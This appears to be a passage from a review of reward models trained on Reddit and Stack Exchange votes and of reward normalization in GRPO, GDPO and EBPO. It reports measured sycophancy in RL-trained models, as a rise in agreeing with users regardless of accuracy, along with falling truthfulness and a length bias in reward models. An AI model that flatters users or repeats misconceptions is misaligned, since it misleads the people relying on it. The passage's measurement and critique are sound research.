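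### KARMA's 40 percent rule

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) labelled individual comments instead of using pairs. They took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities and labelled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40 percent of the score of its parent, the comment it replied to. They trained a small language model to predict this label from the comment, the post, the parent and some neighbouring replies. The model ranked a random rewarding comment above a random unrewarding one 75.0 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.750).

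The rule is meant to correct for community size. If one community has ten times the readers of another, parents and replies should both get about ten times the votes, so the ratio between them stays the same. A general tendency to upvote would cancel out in the same way.

This rule works only if a similar share of the parent's readers see the reply in each community. Suppose half of them read the replies in one community and a fifth do in another. A reply that readers like as much as its parent will get about 50 percent of the parent's score in the first community and 20 percent in the second, so it counts as rewarding only in the first. The rule also uses the parent's score to measure audience size, but that score partly depends on how good the parent was. The same reply needs 200 points under a brilliant comment with 500 points, but only 4 under a dull comment with 10.

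Low scores cause another problem because Reddit comments start with one point. If the parent has two points, the threshold is 0.8, so a reply passes without any votes from other readers. In quiet communities, many replies may therefore be labeled "rewarding" only because the thread had few readers.

Scott and Roberts used the reward model to train six language models with reinforcement learning, once on ordinary chat conversations and once on Reddit conversations. All six got slightly better at recognizing humour. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, all six got worse after training on chat conversations. After training on Reddit conversations, three got worse and three improved, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that factuality fell in every condition.

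The researchers conclude that upvotes themselves favour misconceptions, since truthfulness fell even in models that had seen no Reddit text during this training. They argue that forgetting facts doesn't explain this, because the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly. This is plausible, but they didn't train a comparison model the same way with an unrelated reward, so the training method may have caused part of the fall in truthfulness.

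They also trained a second reward model that saw each comment's subreddit and time of posting. Its AUC was higher, at 0.772, but the language models trained with it were generally worse. They tested this on only two models, each with about a billion parameters:

| Measure | Falcon, no metadata | Falcon, metadata | Pythia, no metadata | Pythia, metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.514 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
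| Bias (lower is better) | −0.239 | −0.226 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Agreeing with users regardless of accuracy (lower is better) | 0.383 | 0.593 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

Falcon got worse on all four measures, while Pythia got worse on two and better on two. Scott and Roberts don't report truthfulness for these versions. They added the subreddit and the posting time at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them made the scores worse. The comparison models had trained on chat conversations, which have no subreddit. If the researchers used the same conversations with the second reward model, they had to supply a subreddit and a posting time for each one, and they don't say what they supplied.

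### Naming the subreddit in ComPO

Kumar and colleagues had found that naming the subreddit helped. Their community-conditioned reward models read the subreddit's name before the question, and they compared these with otherwise identical models that didn't see it. The name improved accuracy on withheld pairs in all five subject areas, but by little:

| Subject | Without the name | With the name |
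|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

For their main experiment, they trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. (*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) extends the comparison with voting to this method.) They asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. In 55 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the subject, it chose the answer from the model that was given the subreddit's name. When they gave that model the name of a random other subreddit in the same subject area, its answers won only 41 to 48 percent of comparisons with its answers for the correct subreddit, so it had learned something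 about particular communities.

Human judges agreed, though less clearly. Across eight subreddits, they preferred the community-conditioned model's answers 46.5 percent of the time and the other model's 37.1 percent, and called the rest ties. The gap was largest for the Conservative subreddit, at 50.6 percent to 27.6 percent. But only 13 percent of the judges were daily users of the subreddit they judged, which means many of the results are outsiders' guesses about what its members would like.

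The improvement was larger in the answers than in the reward models' accuracy. This may be because a reward model compares two comments that people wrote for the same subreddit, and both will usually suit it, whereas a language model that doesn't know the subreddit has to guess what kind of answer to write. Kumar and colleagues also found that the name helped less when the question made the subreddit easy to guess.

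### Why the name helped one project and hurt the other

Kumar and colleagues judged answers by how well they suited a named subreddit, while Scott and Roberts wanted a model that would do better in general and tested it on tasks that belong to no subreddit. A community-conditioned reward model can be more accurate about each community and still score answers poorly when nobody specifies a community or a developer specifies the wrong one.

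The labels matter too. A reward model that knows the community can be written as the sum of two parts:

reward = general level for this community and time + value of this response to this community

Suppose 60 percent of comments pass the 40 percent rule in one subreddit and 20 percent in another. KARMA's second reward model could improve its AUC by learning those two rates, without getting any better at judging individual comments. Scott and Roberts suspect a shortcut of this kind. A subreddit's pass rate is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't teach a language model which response is better. In ComPO, both responses in a pair have the same subreddit, so its overall effect on scores cancels, and the subreddit's name can help only by changing the gap between the two scores. An improvement of one percentage point in pair accuracy is therefore better evidence of local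 norms than KARMA's 2.2-point gain in AUC.

Later studies support the idea that communities approve of different things. In both Reddit studies described earlier, classifiers trained separately for each subreddit predicted approval better on average than a shared one, by between one and eight points. For VASTU, Goyal and colleagues also fine-tuned two four-billion-parameter language models. Giving these models the subreddit's name and description raised their AUC by only 0.01, probably because they had already learned about the communities from the training data. Adding the parent comment helped more, raising AUC by another 0.05.

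Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, used separate models in a tool that helps Reddit moderators find contributions worth rewarding. For each of three subreddits, they trained one model on posts and another on comments. The average AUC was 0.752 for posts and 0.603 for comments. They didn't compare these with a pooled model, so the figures don't show how much separate training helped. The weak result for comments fits VASTU's finding, since the models used features of the comment itself but not the surrounding conversation.

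### Fifteen million pairs from one site

WorldPM shows where more data improves a single shared reward model and where it doesn't. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then tested them on three kinds of judgment.

On adversarial tests, where the worse answer was fluent but wrong or off the point, errors fell steadily with more data at every model size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding questions with known answers, the largest model kept improving, while the smallest didn't improve on any of them. On subjective tests, which record what people or GPT-4 preferred, more data soon stopped helping and sometimes made predictions worse.

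Wang and colleagues attribute some of this to style. Early in training, the model judged 82 percent of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, but some of the test judges still favoured long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but extra training data still didn't help.

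These results are consistent with communities sharing standards of correctness but differing in taste. A model trained on more Stack Exchange votes learns more about what Stack Exchange users want, but the judges in the subjective tests may want something else. Noisy test labels are another possible explanation.

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange because its pairs had worked better than Reddit's or Quora's. A model trained only on the site's mathematics board predicted chatbot users' preferences about as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9 versus 62.8 percent). Much of what a model learns from the votes must therefore carry over between subjects. But the project, World Preference Modeling, trained its models on feedback from only one site's users, so it offers little guidance on how to combine feedback from communities that disagree.

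WorldPM was also a useful starting point for learning from smaller datasets. When the researchers trained the largest model further on about 7,000 expert comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised its accuracy from 69.9 to 77.2 percent on mathematics and from 64.8 to 66.7 percent on chatbot users' preferences. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains were smaller (3.7 and 0.8 points). A developer could train a model on a large pool to learn shared standards, then adapt it to a small community, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this with forums.

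### Normalizing rewards for each prompt

Normalization happens again when a developer uses the reward model to train a language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the language model write several responses to the same prompt and converts their rewards into z-scores:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of rewards for the prompt

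Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one community judges all the responses to a prompt, its offset a and spread b cancel, because a + b·r has the same z-scores as r whenever b is positive. A lenient forum and a harsh one with the same underlying opinions would therefore train the model identically. Each forum's influence on the model then depends largely on how many prompts it judges.

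GRPO also loses the scale of the rewards, as z-scores do, so the model learns as much from two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 as from two with rewards of 0 and 1.

Critics raised a related problem in 2025, that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If half the answers to a question are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only 5 percent are, it is 0.22, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer counts 2.3 times as much. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same.

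For community feedback, this amounts to mean-centering rewards instead of using z-scores, so a forum whose rewards vary widely changes the model more per prompt than one whose rewards vary little.

### When several communities judge the same response

A developer with a reward model for each community usually adds up the models' rewards and applies GRPO to the total. As *Decomposer* (2026) explains, the rewards that vary most can then dominate the result, because GRPO normalizes the total rather than each model's rewards.

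Suppose the two forums' approval rates serve as rewards for the three answers:

| Answer | Large forum, z-score | Small forum, z-score | GRPO on the summed rates | Sum of the two z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | −1.22 | +1.14 | +1.10 | −0.09 |
| Funny, unsourced | +1.22 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −0.07 |
| Plain | 0 | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.16 |

The advantages from the summed rates are almost the same as the small forum's own z-scores. The developer gave both forums a weight of 1, but the small forum's rates are about four times as spread out, so the large forum would have almost no effect on training, and the language model would learn to cite sources and avoid jokes. Dividing the total by its standard deviation can't correct this because it rescales both forums' contributions by the same factor.

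Bradley–Terry training can create such differences in spread by itself. If members of one community choose sourced answers over funny ones 88 percent of the time, their reward model learns a gap of about 2 points. If members of another choose the funny ones 73 percent of the time, their model learns a gap of about 1 point in the other direction. Adding the two rewards gives the first community twice as much influence as the second. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also note in *DARC* that learned rewards often have no fixed zero or unit, so their size isn't a reliable measure of how much people care.

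Liu and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately before adding them, a method they call GDPO:

combined advantage = Σ w_c × (community c's reward − its average for the prompt) / its standard deviation for the prompt

The last column of the table shows this sum with equal weights. GDPO then standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts. If the forums agree about most other prompts, the advantages for those prompts will be much larger, and the three answers here will hardly affect the model. That seems appropriate when two equally weighted communities want nearly opposite things.

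The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose the model writes two responses and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, whether the better response earned one more reward than the other or two more. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the better response earned both rewards and the other earned neither.

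Another of their examples doesn't work. If three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 from one source and 0, 0 and 1 from another, every total is 1 and GRPO provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and add up to zero. The ratings of two communities that disagree completely therefore still cancel out, unless the developer gives one community more weight.

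GDPO did better than GRPO in tests on using software tools, mathematics and coding, with accuracy up to 6.3 percent higher on a set of competition mathematics problems. In the test with software tools, a version of GRPO that subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation matched GDPO's improvement in correctness but never learned the required format. All these rewards came from automatic checks, so the tests don't show how GDPO handles communities with conflicting values. Like any method based on z-scores, GDPO would also magnify the noise in an indifferent community's ratings.

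Giving each community's scores the same spread doesn't guarantee equal results. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model often pursued the easy one almost regardless of how the two were weighted. A community that is easy to please could benefit in the same way. They address this by counting the easy reward only after a response reaches a set score on the hard one. Applied to communities, this would give priority to the approval of the group that is harder to please, which needs an ethical justification.

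### Shrinking the average for a prompt

GRPO estimates each prompt's average from only a few responses, so the estimate is noisy. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, shrink it toward the average for all prompts:

baseline = (1 − S) × average for the prompt + S × average for all prompts

S = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of rewards within a prompt, τ² is the variance between prompts, and G is the number of responses. This is the shrinkage formula used earlier for forums' offsets, with S equal to 1 − ω. If σ² is 0.16, τ² is 0.08 and G is 8, then S is 0.2. If the model fails a question all eight times and its success rate across all questions is 40 percent, the baseline is 0.08. Each failure is then 0.08 below the baseline, whereas GRPO would compare the failures only with one another, and the model would learn nothing from them.

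In Han and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, EBPO did over 11 percent better than GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Like Liu and colleagues, they used rewards that a computer could check, with one standard of correctness for every prompt.

If different communities judged different prompts, shrinkage would bring back part of each community's offset. Suppose a lenient forum's rewards average 0.7, a harsh forum's average 0.3, and the overall average is 0.5. With S at 0.2, the baselines are 0.66 and 0.34, so responses average 0.04 above baseline on the lenient forum's prompts and 0.04 below on the harsh forum's. These constants would average out over very many responses, but with eight per prompt they add noise, nudging the model toward whatever it happened to write for the lenient forum. Shrinking each prompt's baseline toward its own community's average would avoid this.
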